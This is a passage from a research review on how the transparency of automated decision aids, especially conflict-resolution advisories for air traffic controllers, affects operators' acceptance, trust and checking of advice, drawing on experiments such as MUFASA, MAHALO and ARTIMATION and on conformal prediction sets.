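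Real operators often have a second task and severe time pressure. In two further experiments from the same team, either one made people use the aid less well, and transparency did not remove that harm.

The students in Gegoff and colleagues' 2025 experiment could also do the aid's job themselves. Without help, they chose correctly on 86% of practice missions, roughly as accurate as the aid, and took about 17.5 seconds over each correct choice. Operators of a highly automated aid often can't match it, which is why Bainbridge doubted that they could check its decisions.

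The experiments are least realistic in how often the aid fails and how quickly people find out. Students usually learned after each mission whether the aid had been right, but an operator who rejects a recommendation may never know what would have happened. Each student in the 2024 confidence experiment saw 50 wrong recommendations in about two hours. A controller who received 40 advisories an hour from an aid that was wrong once in 1,000 would see one wrong advisory every 25 hours on average.

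## Whether air traffic controllers accept advice more when its basis is shown

When an aid is wrong only once in 1,000 times, its usefulness depends mainly on whether controllers take its advice. Westin reports that poor acceptance by controllers has thwarted several attempts to introduce advanced aids for resolving conflicts. Researchers at Delft University of Technology and their partners have tried two remedies in experiments published since 2014. One was to make the advice resemble what the controller would have done, and the other was to show more of its basis.

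### Controllers who rejected their own solutions

The series began with a European project called MUFASA, which tested whether controllers would accept advice from an aid that solved conflicts exactly as they did. No such aid existed, so the researchers faked one. They had 16 controllers from Shannon, in Ireland, resolve conflicts by hand in two-minute simulations. About two weeks later, the controllers handled the same traffic again, this time with what they thought was automated advice.

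Each advisory replayed either the controller's own earlier solution or a colleague's solution, which was safe but used a different aircraft or manoeuvre. The researchers disguised the repeats by rotating the traffic picture and renaming the points where aircraft left the sector. Controllers said afterwards that they had not recognised their own solutions.

They accepted 337 of the 512 advisories, or about 66%.

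| Condition | Advisories accepted | Average response time |
|---|---|---|
| Controller's own earlier solution | 75.0% | 4.9 seconds |
| Colleague's solution | 56.6% | 5.9 seconds |
| Heavier traffic | 74.6% | 5.1 seconds |
| Lighter traffic | 57.0% | 5.7 seconds |

Conformance clearly raised acceptance, but heavy traffic raised it almost as much. Westin suspects that busy controllers did not fully evaluate the advice. If so, they accepted more of it partly because they checked it less.

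MUFASA also compared management by consent with management by exception, giving controllers 15 seconds to answer in both conditions. The conditions differed only if time ran out, and controllers usually answered within about six seconds, so the researchers merged the two.

Controllers rejected 64 of the 256 replays of their own solutions, which puzzled the researchers more than any other result. All the controllers used the simplified solution-space diagram, which gave no reasons, so they may not have understood the advice. A controller who couldn't see what a plan was meant to achieve might reject it, even after devising the same plan two weeks earlier. If that is the explanation, a clearer display should raise acceptance.

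The controllers might also have distrusted advice from a machine or changed their minds about the conflict. The researchers had told them that the advice would always work but might not be the best solution, and had encouraged them to find one they preferred. These instructions could easily have led controllers to reject advice even when it was clear.

### Clearer displays and the same acceptance

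In *Effects of transparency on the acceptance of automated resolution advisories*, Goritzlehner, Borst and colleagues (2014) tested whether 12 aerospace students accepted automated advice more when its basis was shown. Transparency had no overall effect on acceptance, but its effect varied with the geometry of the conflict. They recommended a larger experiment with professional controllers.

Students may be poor stand-ins for professional controllers, who rarely resolve conflicts by changing an aircraft's speed. *A Survey on Personalized Conflict Resolution Approaches in Air Traffic Control* (2025) describes undergraduates who, after three hours of training, resolved 19% of conflicts by changing speed and only 9% by changing heading.

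In 2015 Westin and colleagues separately tested three possible reasons why controllers had rejected solutions in MUFASA: the display, distrust of machines and changes of mind. In the display test, nine Swedish trainees used both the simplified solution-space diagram and the full one with its triangles. Each trainee received four advisories on the same right-angle conflict, one of each type with each display.

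The trainees accepted 26 of the 36 advisories (72.2%), and the display made no difference to how often they accepted them. They found the full diagram more cluttered, but thought it gave a better overview and made the reasoning behind a solution much easier to understand.

This was a weak test of whether explanations help, because the two diagrams contained the same information and neither showed the reasons for the aid's advice. Westin and colleagues suspect that the difference between them was too subtle.

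The full diagram may also have changed what some trainees wanted to do. Trainees tended to use more speed changes with it, although three people accounted for most of the difference. Westin points out that the "own" solutions came from work with the simplified diagram. A trainee who could now see that slowing one aircraft would work might no longer want the turn he or she had chosen before.

Five experienced controllers received advice that supposedly came from either a colleague or a machine. They accepted 19 of 20 advisories, though some said afterwards that they had accepted advice they disagreed with. The test revealed little about distrust, because acceptance was so high that neither the source nor conformance could have made much difference to it.

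The test of whether controllers changed their minds was more useful. Fourteen controllers, including the trainees, solved the same conflict four times by hand. Most were broadly consistent, for example in whether they sent the aircraft they were controlling in front of the other one or behind it. They were less consistent about the details, and only three always turned the same aircraft to the right. A controller who turns one aircraft this week and the other next week could understand last week's solution and still reject it. This probably explains MUFASA's 64 rejections better than an unclear display does.

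Delft researchers tested the display again in 2019 with 16 participants in two groups. One group's display explicitly showed the variables the aid used in its reasoning, while the other group had to infer them from the picture. The groups did not differ significantly in acceptance, workload or frustration. Both could preview the aid's solution beside their own, but neither made full use of this. The group with the explicit variables received more short-term collision alerts, which counts against that display, but a few individuals could account for the difference in groups this small. The experiment compared two ways of showing the reasoning, so it can't establish whether either is better than showing none.

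Despite these results, people may still learn from a more transparent display. In *Ecological Approach to Increase Agent Transparency in Semi-Automated Air Traffic Control* (Berning, 2021), ten participants answered questions about a route-planning algorithm's decisions. They understood the decisions better with more transparent displays, and felt that they did. Displays that started from the algorithm's goal worked better for questions about its strategy, while displays that started from its constraints were more useful for predicting its reasons. The traffic pictures were static, so participants didn't have to follow the algorithm's reasoning while aircraft converged.

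### What nine trainees can show

An experiment that finds no difference between two displays may simply be too small to detect one. In the trainee study, each display had 18 advisories and an acceptance rate of about 72%. If every answer were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the difference between the displays would be about

±1.96 × √[2 × 0.72 × 0.28 / 18]

or 29 percentage points in either direction. The full diagram could therefore have had a larger effect than the 18 points that conformance had in MUFASA, and the experiment might still have missed it. MUFASA had 256 advisories of each type, which narrows the same interval to about eight points.

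To have an 80% chance of detecting a change in acceptance from *p*₁ to *p*₂, a researcher needs roughly this many advisories for each display:

*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

For a rise from 72% to 82%, *n* is about 270, 15 times what the trainee study had. The formula is only a guide, because answers from the same controller are not independent and comparing people with themselves can reduce the number needed. But an experiment the size of the trainee study would probably miss a ten-point gain, which would matter to anyone introducing an aid.

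Even with small samples, at least one of these experiments would probably have shown a marked improvement if unclear displays had been the main reason controllers rejected advice.

### MAHALO

The Delft group and its partners tested both remedies together in a larger project called MAHALO, which produced the Italian and Swedish simulations with 34 controllers. Westin and colleagues excluded two controllers because of faulty data, leaving 18 in Italy and 14 in Sweden. These controllers averaged 21 years in the job in Italy and 16.5 in Sweden.

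Each controller first solved 36 conflicts by hand. Four to six weeks later, they supervised an automated agent that handled the routine traffic and gave advice on conflicts. The advice came in three kinds:

- **Personal** advice followed the individual controller's habits. The researchers wanted to train a machine-learning model for each person but had too little data, so they worked out each controller's preferences from patterns in six solutions to each conflict.
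- **Group** advice came from a neural network trained on the controllers' combined solutions.
- **Optimised** advice ignored their preferences. A program learned by trial and error to keep aircraft apart with as little detour as possible.

Each controller faced each of two conflicts nine times, once for every combination of advice and display. The three displays, described earlier, were the heading alone, the heading with the diagram, and the heading with the diagram and a short text.

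The effects of conformance were much less tidy than in MUFASA:

| Conflict | Separation planned by optimised advice | Advice with the highest agreement ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Italy, first | 6.6 nautical miles | Optimised |
| Italy, second | 7.7 nautical miles | No clear winner |
| Sweden, first | 10.7 nautical miles | Personal and optimised |
| Sweden, second | 10.5 nautical miles | Personal and group |

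In the first Italian conflict, controllers rated the optimised advice as closer to their own solutions than the personal advice was. This suggests that the personal advice did not capture individual controllers' habits well. Most controllers had varied which aircraft they turned, which way they turned it and how much separation they left, so six solutions were an unreliable basis for modelling anyone's habits.

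Transparency had no significant main effect on how controllers responded to the advice. The results leaned towards less favourable responses on the fuller displays, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. In the second Italian conflict, as the display showed more, controllers agreed more with the group advice but less with the personal and optimised advice.

Part of the reason may be that the controllers had little left to learn from an explanation. When the Swedish controllers saw personal advice as a bare line, the middle half of their ratings of their own understanding lay between 5 and 6 on a six-point scale. They had also solved each conflict six times by hand before the main simulation. An explanation might help more when a controller faces an unfamiliar conflict.

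### How a clearer display can lower acceptance

Westin and colleagues attribute the negative trend to the separation controllers prefer. A controller who prefers eight miles between aircraft may accept a turn that looks fine when the display shows only a line, but change it when the text gives a planned separation of 6.6 miles. The same figure would reassure a controller who prefers seven.

The researchers divided the controllers at each site by whether their usual separation was closer to the optimised plan or farther from it. In the second Italian conflict, with the fullest display, the closer group was more accepting of the advice. Half of that group left the planned separation essentially unchanged, while the median change in the farther group was 2.57 miles. In the first Italian conflict, the farther group agreed with the advice more than the closer group when the display showed only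 a line. With the fullest display, the closer group agreed more, but this difference was not statistically significant.

This account is sensible, and the reversal is what we would expect if it were right, but the evidence for it is thin. Each group had only nine people in Italy and seven in Sweden, and the researchers divided them after noticing a pattern in their separations. Seven measures, three displays and four conflicts allow 84 comparisons between the groups. At the usual threshold, about four would be significant by chance, and the researchers report 11. That is more than chance would normally produce, but the measures overlap, and any one of the 11 could be due to chance.

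Several of the differences were also statistically significant with only one display, though they pointed the same way with the others. To show that the display widened the gap, the researchers would have had to test whether the gap differed between displays.

If they are right, average acceptance is a poor measure of what a display does. Suppose that controllers accept 80% of advice when they can't see the planned separation, but that when they can see it, those who like the plan accept 95% and those who dislike it accept 50%. If half of the controllers like the plan, showing the separation lowers average acceptance from 80% to 72.5%. If four in five like it, acceptance rises to 86%, and if two in three like it, acceptance stays at 80%. The display affects each group the same way in all three cases, but an experimenter who looked only at the average would report that it was harmful in the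 first, helpful in the second and useless in the third.

### Is lower acceptance a failure?

Westin and colleagues call the general aim of raising acceptance of "optimal" advice misleading, because what is optimal depends partly on the user. They disagree that a rejected advisory is a waste, though it may look like one to an organisation that has paid for the aid.

The researchers' own optimised advice supports them. It planned for about seven miles of separation in Italy and more than ten in Sweden, partly because the researchers had given the program different options at the two sites. In the second Swedish conflict, both groups of controllers reduced the separation, the farther group by a median of 3.24 miles. Less separation often means a shorter detour, so these controllers may have improved on the optimised plan, but the published results don't include the distance flown, which is needed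 to check this.

The results also do not show that the controllers' judgement improved. The advice was meant to be safe, so some of the changes may have been improvements and others may have been only habit.

Such changes probably add little time. If accepting an advisory takes five seconds and reworking it takes 20, a fall in acceptance from 80% to 70% raises the average time from 8 seconds to 9.5. A controller who needs 20 seconds to solve a conflict unaided would still save more than half of that time.

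Overriding the advice could do more harm if the aid uses information the controller doesn't have. Westin expects future aids to account for a larger volume of airspace and for effects elsewhere in the network. Such an aid might recommend an unusually tight turn because a wider one would cause a conflict in the next sector. A display that showed the separation but not this reason would encourage the controller to override the advice out of personal preference. The remedy is to show the reason too, because hiding the separation would only conceal the disagreement.

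Designers could also remove the disagreement by letting controllers set the separation they want, which Westin and colleagues suggest researching. The aid could then optimise within that limit, so controllers would have less reason to rework its advice. The display could still show the planned separation.

The MAHALO team's later guidelines favour showing less information even more strongly. In *Learning for Air Traffic Management*, Cocchioni, Bonelli and colleagues (2023) conclude that the project found the greatest benefits when advice was highly personalised and transparency was low. They say transparency "is not required" as long as the system is doing the right thing. They would concentrate explanations on cases where the controller and the aid disagree, and they think showing the planned separation between aircraft is enough when time is short.

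The recommendation about disagreements is good, but the first conclusion is too strong. Conformance had inconsistent effects in MAHALO, and controllers preferred the optimised advice in the first Italian conflict. "The right thing" also effectively means what the controller would have done, which is a reasonable substitute for correctness only when all the advice is safe.

### Controller studies in 2025 and 2026

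The 2025 survey of 16 papers on personalised conflict advice concluded that personalisation generally improves acceptance. In one experiment it describes, Guleria and colleagues offered controllers a familiar solution, an efficient one and a compromise. Controllers liked the familiar solution best and the compromise almost as much. An aid that offers compromises may therefore gain much of the efficiency without losing many users.

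The survey also suggests that experience affects how readily controllers accept other people's solutions. Guleria and colleagues compared two controllers. One accepted another person's solution only when it looked identical to the one he or she would have chosen. The other, who had less radar experience, sometimes adopted a colleague's approach because it seemed more efficient. Two people are too few to establish a pattern, but if the difference is general, a display that explains the benefits of an unfamiliar solution might persuade newer controllers more than veterans.

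According to the survey, transparency can also lead a controller to reject a familiar solution by showing that it is inefficient. This would fit the second Italian conflict in MAHALO, where agreement with personal advice fell as the display showed more information.

Some newer work focuses more on letting controllers inspect automation than on getting them to accept it. *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* describes a replay tool, built for the Mallard agent, that lets controllers and instructors step back through how the agent classified a conflict, which strategy it chose and how it changed the plan. The tool is meant for review after a simulation, when there is no advice to accept or reject. *Eliciting operational requirements for transparent adaptive automation strategies in air traffic control* (2026) specifies an assistant that takes over non-critical tasks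 as demand changes, with an interface that lets controllers inspect each handover as it happens.

In *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control*, British researchers Procter, De Ath and colleagues (2026) returned to asking controllers what they thought of an agent's behaviour. The controllers thought aloud as they watched two agents run a simulated sector. Hawk followed rules, and Falcon optimised plans for many aircraft at once. The display highlighted the aircraft that had influenced each decision and, for Falcon, also drew the planned routes.

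Controllers found Hawk easier to interpret than Falcon, although Falcon's display showed more. One said Falcon's plans were useful but "a lot to interpret". The highlighting helped controllers work out why an agent had acted as it did, but it didn't always improve their opinion of the agent. They couldn't see why Hawk was still giving headings to an aircraft that could have gone back to its own navigation, which they called "over controlling".

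MAHALO's controllers may have changed advice because of a personal preference about separation. The British controllers were applying standards that they expected any competent colleague to meet, so their objections are harder to attribute to preference. Procter and colleagues found that controllers might not trust an agent that fell short of those standards, even if it was transparent and safe.

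The findings are preliminary, and the controllers only watched, so nobody measured acceptance. But the sessions did show a change in attitude that would not be visible from a single response to each advisory. After seeing an agent fail to plan early for a pair of aircraft, and then seeing it happen again, one controller described "a sort of increasing amount of negativity towards it".

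## Showing alternative solutions beside the recommendation

An aid usually evaluates many solutions before it recommends one. If the display showed some of the others, operators could compare them with the recommendation and choose a different one if they preferred it. But every extra option takes time to read, and operators may repeat work the aid has just done.

A ranked list like CORA's requires the least work from the operator. The controller reads down until an option seems good enough, and often stops at the first. The ranking depends on the aid's criteria, which the list may not show. The options can also be nearly identical. If the best solution is a 15-degree right turn, the next two may be right turns of 16 and 17 degrees, so the controller doesn't learn whether a climb would work.

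Designers can instead draw a map of every solution the algorithm explored. Zou and Borst, in *Investigating Transparency Needs for Supervising Unmanned Air Traffic Management Systems*, distinguish this from showing the limits on solutions. The solution-space diagram shows those limits by marking which headings are safe, whether or not the aid considered them. A blank area on the map of explored solutions could be unsafe or untried, and the controller still has to turn the shaded areas into instructions. Zou and Borst asked 12 controllers and 12 drone operators what they would want to see when supervising automated drone traffic. Both groups typically preferred information about the situation to information about the algorithm's inner workings.

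A display can also offer a few options without recommending one. The aid rules out the rest, and the operator chooses. Or the display can give the evidence for and against each option, which the operator has to weigh. In some versions the operator also has to think of the option first.

### ARTIMATION

The European project ARTIMATION compared a display that showed only a solution with two that showed alternatives. It tested them with 11 experts, most of them instructors, and 10 students about to leave training for their first control centre (Hurter, Degas and colleagues, *Examining Decision-Making in Air Traffic Control*).

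The aid was a genetic algorithm, which improves a population of candidate solutions over many rounds. Each candidate was a complete set of routes for the aircraft in the conflict. The algorithm scored candidates on how long any conflict lasted, how long the routes were and how many turns they needed. It kept mostly the best ones, then altered and recombined them for the next round.

The simplest display showed the routes the algorithm chose, the instructions to give and the smallest distance between the aircraft. The heat map added the routes the algorithm had explored, with green areas for safe changes and red areas for changes that brought aircraft too close. It let a controller see how long a turn could wait. The storyboard showed the solution step by step, along with a less efficient alternative and a "limit" solution for a controller who didn't act right away.

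Participants watched each conflict develop for 45 seconds, studied one display for 30 to 60 seconds, and then drew the solution they wanted.

| Display | Experts' understanding (out of 5) | Students' understanding (out of 5) | Experts who preferred it | Students who preferred it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solution only | 4.0 | 4.4 | 11 of 11 | 6 of 10 |
| Heat map | 3.5 | 4.1 | 0 | 3 of 10 |
| Storyboard | 3.2 | 3.7 | 0 | 1 of 10 |

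Participants rated their own understanding highest with the display that gave no explanation, although only its advantage over the storyboard was statistically significant across the whole group. Someone who sees one sensible route may feel that it needs no explaining, and may notice gaps in their understanding only when the display presents other routes.

Experts found the display with only the solution significantly more acceptable than either of the other displays, mainly because they could decide faster with it. Students' ratings did not differ significantly between displays. Students trusted the solutions more than experts did and agreed with them more often, especially with the heat map.

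Hurter and colleagues think experts and students used the aid differently. Experts compared its solution with their own and expected theirs to be better. Students gave both solutions equal weight, so a mismatch could make them doubt a good plan. Alternatives could ease that doubt by showing that several solutions work, but they could also increase it.

Both groups rated how much each tool would improve their work, and the students were more optimistic. But the researchers measured performance only through these ratings and did not report whether people drew better solutions after seeing the alternatives, so ARTIMATION is evidence about what controllers like.

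*Explainable artificial intelligence in air traffic control* (2026), a second analysis apparently based on the same 21 people, compares the heat map with the bare solution. Brain recordings indicated a lower mental workload with the heat map, but ratings of work performance did not differ. The paper also concludes that the heat map made people more willing to use the aid. The 2024 paper reported the opposite from the same two questions, and its account is more believable because 17 of the 21 participants had said they preferred the bare solution.

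The workload result could still be right. The heat map may have made a solution easier to check in the time allowed, but controllers at work would also care how long the check took.

Participants found one good use for the heat map. If the algorithm didn't account for turbulence, for example, the green areas would show where else an aircraft could go. But participants also worried that the colours would hide other information on the radar screen.

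A less obvious problem with the heat map is that whether one aircraft's route is safe can depend on which route the other takes. If two aircraft are flying straight at each other, they will pass safely if both turn right or both turn left, but if one turns right and the other left, they will drift to the same side and stay in conflict. A map that adds up all the safe solutions would colour both sides green for both aircraft, although two of the four combinations are dangerous. On ARTIMATION's map, overlapping red and green meant that an aircraft could use the area if the other one moved far enough. The controller could see that the routes depended on each other, but not which ones were safe together.

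Showing more options from the same search also doesn't change the criteria used to rank them. The experts said they would often make small changes to several flights so that none had a long detour, whereas the algorithm ranked plans higher if they moved few aircraft. Its ten best solutions would probably have been ten versions of the plan the experts disliked. Hurter and colleagues suggest generating solutions with different criteria, which would give controllers a more useful choice.

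Most participants saw little use for the aid when only two aircraft were in conflict. With three or more, they thought the solution alone could help, but that displays with more information would be less useful. So the alternatives were hardest to read when a controller would most want help.

*Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence in Air Traffic Management* (Cocchioni, Bonelli and colleagues, 2023) combines the lessons of ARTIMATION and MAHALO. It recommends transparency for work without much time pressure, such as planning. It also recommends that an aid give its advice before the operator has decided what to do. Controllers would then not have to give up a plan they had already formed, but an experiment with pilots suggests that early advice has its own drawback.

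### Recommending a route before the pilot has looked

In *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994) gave 30 airline pilots four flights with bad weather ahead and asked them to choose what the aircraft should do. Ten pilots sketched their own routes on a map while the computer worked out fuel and arrival times. Another ten could also ask the computer for the shortest route within limits they set on turbulence and rain. The last ten had all these tools, and the computer also suggested a route as soon as the problem appeared.

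On the third flight, from Cheyenne to San Antonio, the computer's automatic suggestion was poor. The program treated the forecast as certain, so it suggested a route east between two severe thunderstorms that could have merged. If pilots relaxed the limits to allow light turbulence and light rain, the computer proposed a better route to the west.

| Version | First flight: chose the computer's route | Third flight: chose the poor eastern route | Third flight: worked out more than one kind of route |
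|---|---|---|---|
| Sketching only | 2 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Routes on request | 9 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Automatic suggestion | 9 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

The last column is surprising because pilots who received the automatic suggestion for the third flight worked out alternatives more often than anyone else, yet four of them still chose the bad route. Several sketched a western route, saw that it had moderate turbulence at some altitudes near the end, and rejected it for that reason alone. They had no other alternative in mind, so they went back to the computer's suggestion without examining it as closely as they had the western route. One of these pilots said afterwards that he would have preferred the western route.

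The early suggestion therefore seems to have become the default. People replaced it only with an alternative that had no obvious faults, but didn't hold the suggestion itself to that standard. If this is right, showing more alternatives won't help much unless people apply the same tests to every option, including the suggestion.

Sketching also made pilots look at different things. On the first flight, the pilots who sketched had to choose each leg in turn, so they zoomed in where one leg ran close to the storm. This made them wonder what would happen if the forecast was wrong, and six of the ten chose a wider detour. Pilots shown a complete route mostly checked it on the national map, where it looked fine. All the routes chosen on that flight were reasonable, so the extra caution made no difference there, but it might have on the third flight.

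Smith, McCoy and colleagues, in *An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning*, say that on the third flight one design caused four times as many pilots to accept a poor plan, but the counts were only four and one. By Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small samples, two groups of ten would differ by at least this much about 30% of the time by chance. The pilots' spoken reasoning is better evidence than the ratio because it shows how the suggestion affected them.

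Pilots who sketched their own routes without suggestions also made poor choices. On the second flight, four of the ten sketching pilots went south around a storm, which took about eight minutes longer and used about 3% more fuel than going north. Three of the sketching pilots hadn't looked at the winds. On the third flight, one flew so far around the weather that he used 24% more fuel than the sensible western route needed. The sketching pilot who chose the poor eastern route found it without the computer's help.

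Layton and colleagues suggested that the computer should show the best route of each kind, such as the best one north of a storm and the best one south of it. This would avoid near-identical options, and the pilot would have to compare routes to choose one. They had not tested the idea, and warned that pilots might fixate on the routes offered and miss a better one.

If the computer is wrong about the weather, it will probably be wrong about every route on the list, so comparing them won't expose the mistake. A display would also have to show how each route would fare if the storm moved 20 miles, or let pilots easily check.

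The fourth flight shows why recommending a single "best" route can be wrong. Going north of an isolated storm was slightly quicker, but the storm was moving that way. Ten of the 30 pilots chose to go south, which took three minutes longer and used about 2% more fuel. Neither choice was a mistake. A single recommendation makes this trade-off for pilots, but a display showing both routes and their drawbacks would have let them make it quickly themselves.

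### Why pilots stopped looking at other airports

A display that makes alternatives easy to examine can also give people less reason to examine them. In *Effects of Transparency on Pilot Trust and Agreement*, Sadler, Battiste and colleagues had 12 airline pilots act as ground-based dispatchers who had to quickly find airports for several aircraft. A NASA planning tool recommended an airport and runway for each aircraft.

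The least transparent display showed pilots the recommendation and basic facts about the weather, the aircraft and the airports. A fuller version added a risk rating for the recommended airport and, on request, for the others. The fullest version also let pilots see the reasons for the ratings.

As the display showed more information, pilots trusted the planner more and agreed with it more often. They were also less likely to check the recommendation or explore other airports. They checked more when every available airport was risky, which suggests they were still thinking about the decision.

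Greater trust and less checking can be good or bad. A risk rating with reasons may answer the question that would have sent a pilot to look at other airports, which saves time. It may also make the recommendation look so thoroughly worked out that looking further seems pointless. Trust and checking change in the same way in both cases, so researchers would need to include some wrong recommendations to tell them apart.

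Lyons, Sadler and colleagues, in *Shaping Trust Through Transparent Design*, ran a similar test with 13 pilots and an emergency-landing aid. Pilots saw the existing display, a version with a numerical estimate of how likely a landing was to succeed, or a version with the reasons for the recommendation. Pilots trusted the aid most when it showed the reasons.

### Sets of likely answers

Conformal prediction, a method used in research on AI-assisted decisions, is a more formal way to decide how many options to show. It turns an AI model's probabilities into a set of answers that contains the right one a chosen percentage of the time, such as 90%. The set is small when a few answers have most of the probability and grows as the probability spreads across more of them.

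Suppose an aid diagnoses which of ten faults has set off an alarm. Its engineers have 99 past alarms with known causes, and for each they look up the probability the aid gave to the true cause. They then find the highest cut-off that the true cause reached in enough of these cases. With *n* past cases and a target rate of 1 − *α*, "enough" means at least

(*n* + 1)(1 − *α*)

rounded up, or 90 of the 99 for a 90% target. If the cut-off turns out to be 15%, the display shows every fault to which the aid gives at least 15%. For a 95% target, the true cause must reach the cut-off in 95 cases, so the cut-off might fall to 6%.

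| Aid's probabilities for the likeliest faults | Faults shown at 90% | Faults shown at 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 92%, 5%, 3% | 1 | 1 |
| 70%, 20%, 6%, 4% | 2 | 3 |
| 35%, 25%, 20%, 12%, 8% | 3 | 5 |

The method works even if the aid's probabilities are badly off, because the cut-off comes from the aid's actual record, though a poor aid will produce large sets. But new alarms have to resemble the old ones, and the guarantee holds only on average across all alarms. The set could contain the true fault for 78 of 80 common alarms but only 12 of 20 rare ones, which is 90% overall. An operator who relied on that figure would be far too confident about the rare alarms.

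A higher target makes the set more likely to contain the answer but gives the operator more options to sort through. The next table shows an invented example in which operators always choose from the set and pick the true fault less reliably as the set grows.

| Target rate | Average faults shown | Novice picks the true fault if shown | Novice correct, of 100 | Expert picks the true fault if shown | Expert correct, of 100 |
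|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1 | 100% | 80 | 100% | 80 |
| 90% | 2 | 95% | 85.5 | 98% | 88.2 |
| 95% | 3 | 88% | 83.6 | 96% | 91.2 |
| 99% | 6 | 75% | 74.3 | 93% | 92.1 |
| 100% | 10 | 70% | 70 | 90% | 90 |

The novice does best with about two faults on the screen and the expert with about six. At 100% coverage, the display lists every fault, so the aid contributes nothing. An expert can handle a longer list by using what they know to tell the faults apart, so the right length depends on the person as well as the model. It also depends on the time available, which the table does not include.

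Experiments with people support showing alternatives, with some exceptions. *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell et al., 2024) reports a randomised trial in which people were more accurate with conformal sets than with fixed-size sets that had the same coverage. The varying set size apparently helps, perhaps because it shows people which cases need more thought.

Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*, compared conformal prediction sets with showing the model's top guess or its top few. On easy images, the sets were no better and sometimes worse. They helped with images unlike those the model had learned from, especially when the sets were small. This is encouraging because operators most need alternatives in unfamiliar cases, but the coverage guarantee doesn't hold for those cases.

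People can also misuse a good set by choosing something outside it. *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* (Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2024) found that people did better when they could choose only from the set than when they could overrule it. *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (Straitouri and colleagues, 2025) extended this to a series of linked decisions. In a wildfire-containment game with 1,600 participants, an AI agent narrowed the actions available to the people it supported. They scored about 30% better than people playing alone and about 2% better than the agent. The system adjusted the number of available actions according to how well people did, rather than to guarantee a hit rate.

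This is the clearest evidence here that people and an aid can do better together than either can alone when the aid offers options and lets the person choose. But it came from a game, where the only penalty for wrongly excluding an action was lost points. A controller who saw that the aid had left out the only safe turn would need to be able to issue it anyway.

A more basic difficulty with using these sets for aircraft is that a conflict may have dozens of safe solutions, and nobody finds out how the unused ones would have gone, whereas an alarm has a true cause that engineers can usually establish later. Before promising that a set contains a good solution 95% of the time, the designers would have to define "good", which the controllers in MAHALO disagreed about. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (Hullman et al., 2025) makes the related criticism that a coverage guarantee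 describes how often the set contains the answer but doesn't show people how to choose from it.

### Evidence for and against, with no recommendation

Tim Miller, an AI researcher (not the Christopher Miller who proposed displaced transparency), thinks decision aids shouldn't recommend an answer and then explain it. In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023), he argues that this approach focuses on the machine's answer and leaves the person to accept or reject it. People often don't study the explanation, which covers only the option the machine chose.

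Miller compares two imaginary advisers. Bluster announces a recommendation and justifies it. Prudence asks what you are thinking and gives you the evidence for and against it, then does the same for any other idea you want to consider. Miller calls the second approach "evaluative AI". It can still help narrow down the options, but people decide which ones to pursue.

One way to calculate the evidence is to ask how much more likely an observation *e* would be if a hypothesis *h* were true than if it were false. The weight of evidence is

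ln [*P*(*e* | *h*) / *P*(*e* | not *h*)]

A positive number supports the hypothesis and a negative one counts against it. If the observations are independent once the cause is known, their weights can be added.

Suppose an operator suspects that a pump has failed. Low pressure occurs in 80% of pump failures and 20% of other faults, so it has a weight of ln 4, or +1.39. A normal motor current occurs in 10% of pump failures and 50% of other faults, so it has a weight of ln 0.2, or −1.61. The weights add up to −0.22, so an operator who initially put the probability of pump failure at 50% should now put it at 44%.

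An aid that gave only a recommendation would probably indicate that the fault was elsewhere. The evidence display shows two strong observations that almost cancel out. If the operator knows that the current sensor has been unreliable all week and ignores its reading, the probability of pump failure rises to 80%. The operator can therefore correct the aid's conclusion without knowing anything about its algorithm. Neither a ranked list nor a prediction set would allow this.

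Le, Miller and colleagues (2024) tested a display based on these weights in *Towards the New XAI*. People made more accurate decisions with it than when they received a recommendation with an explanation, or an explanation alone. They also relied on the AI less when it was wrong, but were slightly more likely than people given recommendations to reject it when it was right. This balance is better than in most of the Australian vehicle experiments, where fuller displays did little to help people catch wrong advice.

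However, weighing evidence takes longer than approving an answer, and ARTIMATION's experts had already objected to the time a heat map took. Miller's approach also relies on the person to come up with a hypothesis worth testing. An experienced engineer diagnosing a slow fault can do that, but the out-of-practice operators Bainbridge worried about may need the aid to suggest where to start.

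## Transparency at higher degrees of automation and when automation fails

Bainbridge expected that the more of a job people hand over to automation, the worse they cope when they have to take it back. If she was right, a more automated aid improves results when it works but worsens them when it fails. Advocates of showing operators more information think a good display can reduce the harm from a failure. Advocates of showing less can reply that a reliable aid rarely fails, so operators shouldn't have to read the extra information every day.

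### The lumberjack effect

Christopher Wickens, who helped devise the four-stage scheme for classifying automation, calls this trade-off the "lumberjack effect", because taller trees fall harder. *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, by Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, describes the main evidence for it, a 2014 meta-analysis by Onnasch, Wickens, Li and Manzey. The meta-analysis covers 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation (the "DOA" of the title).

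Few of those experiments reported effect sizes, so the researchers used ranks. They ranked the conditions in each experiment by degree of automation and again by results, treating two results as tied unless they differed significantly. They then calculated Kendall's tau, which measures how well two rankings agree:

*τ* = (*C* − *D*) / √(*N*₁ × *N*₂)

*C* is the number of pairs of conditions that are in the same order in both rankings, and *D* is the number that are in opposite orders. *N*₁ and *N*₂ are the numbers of untied pairs in each ranking. If the most automated of three conditions gives the best results and the other two tie, *τ* is 2/√(3 × 2), or 0.82.

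| Outcome | Experiments | Average *τ* with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after the automation breaks down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Rated workload | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

More automation generally helped while it worked, and people generally did worse after it failed. These averages don't show how much worse, because a small but statistically significant difference counts as much as a large one, and an experiment too small to detect a difference counts as zero.

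The trade-off looked steepest when automation went from analysing information to choosing an action, as any aid that recommends a single solution does. Across the six experiments that compared conditions on either side of that boundary, the average was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 after a breakdown. The second figure is tentative because only two of the six measured performance after a breakdown, and the same research group ran both.

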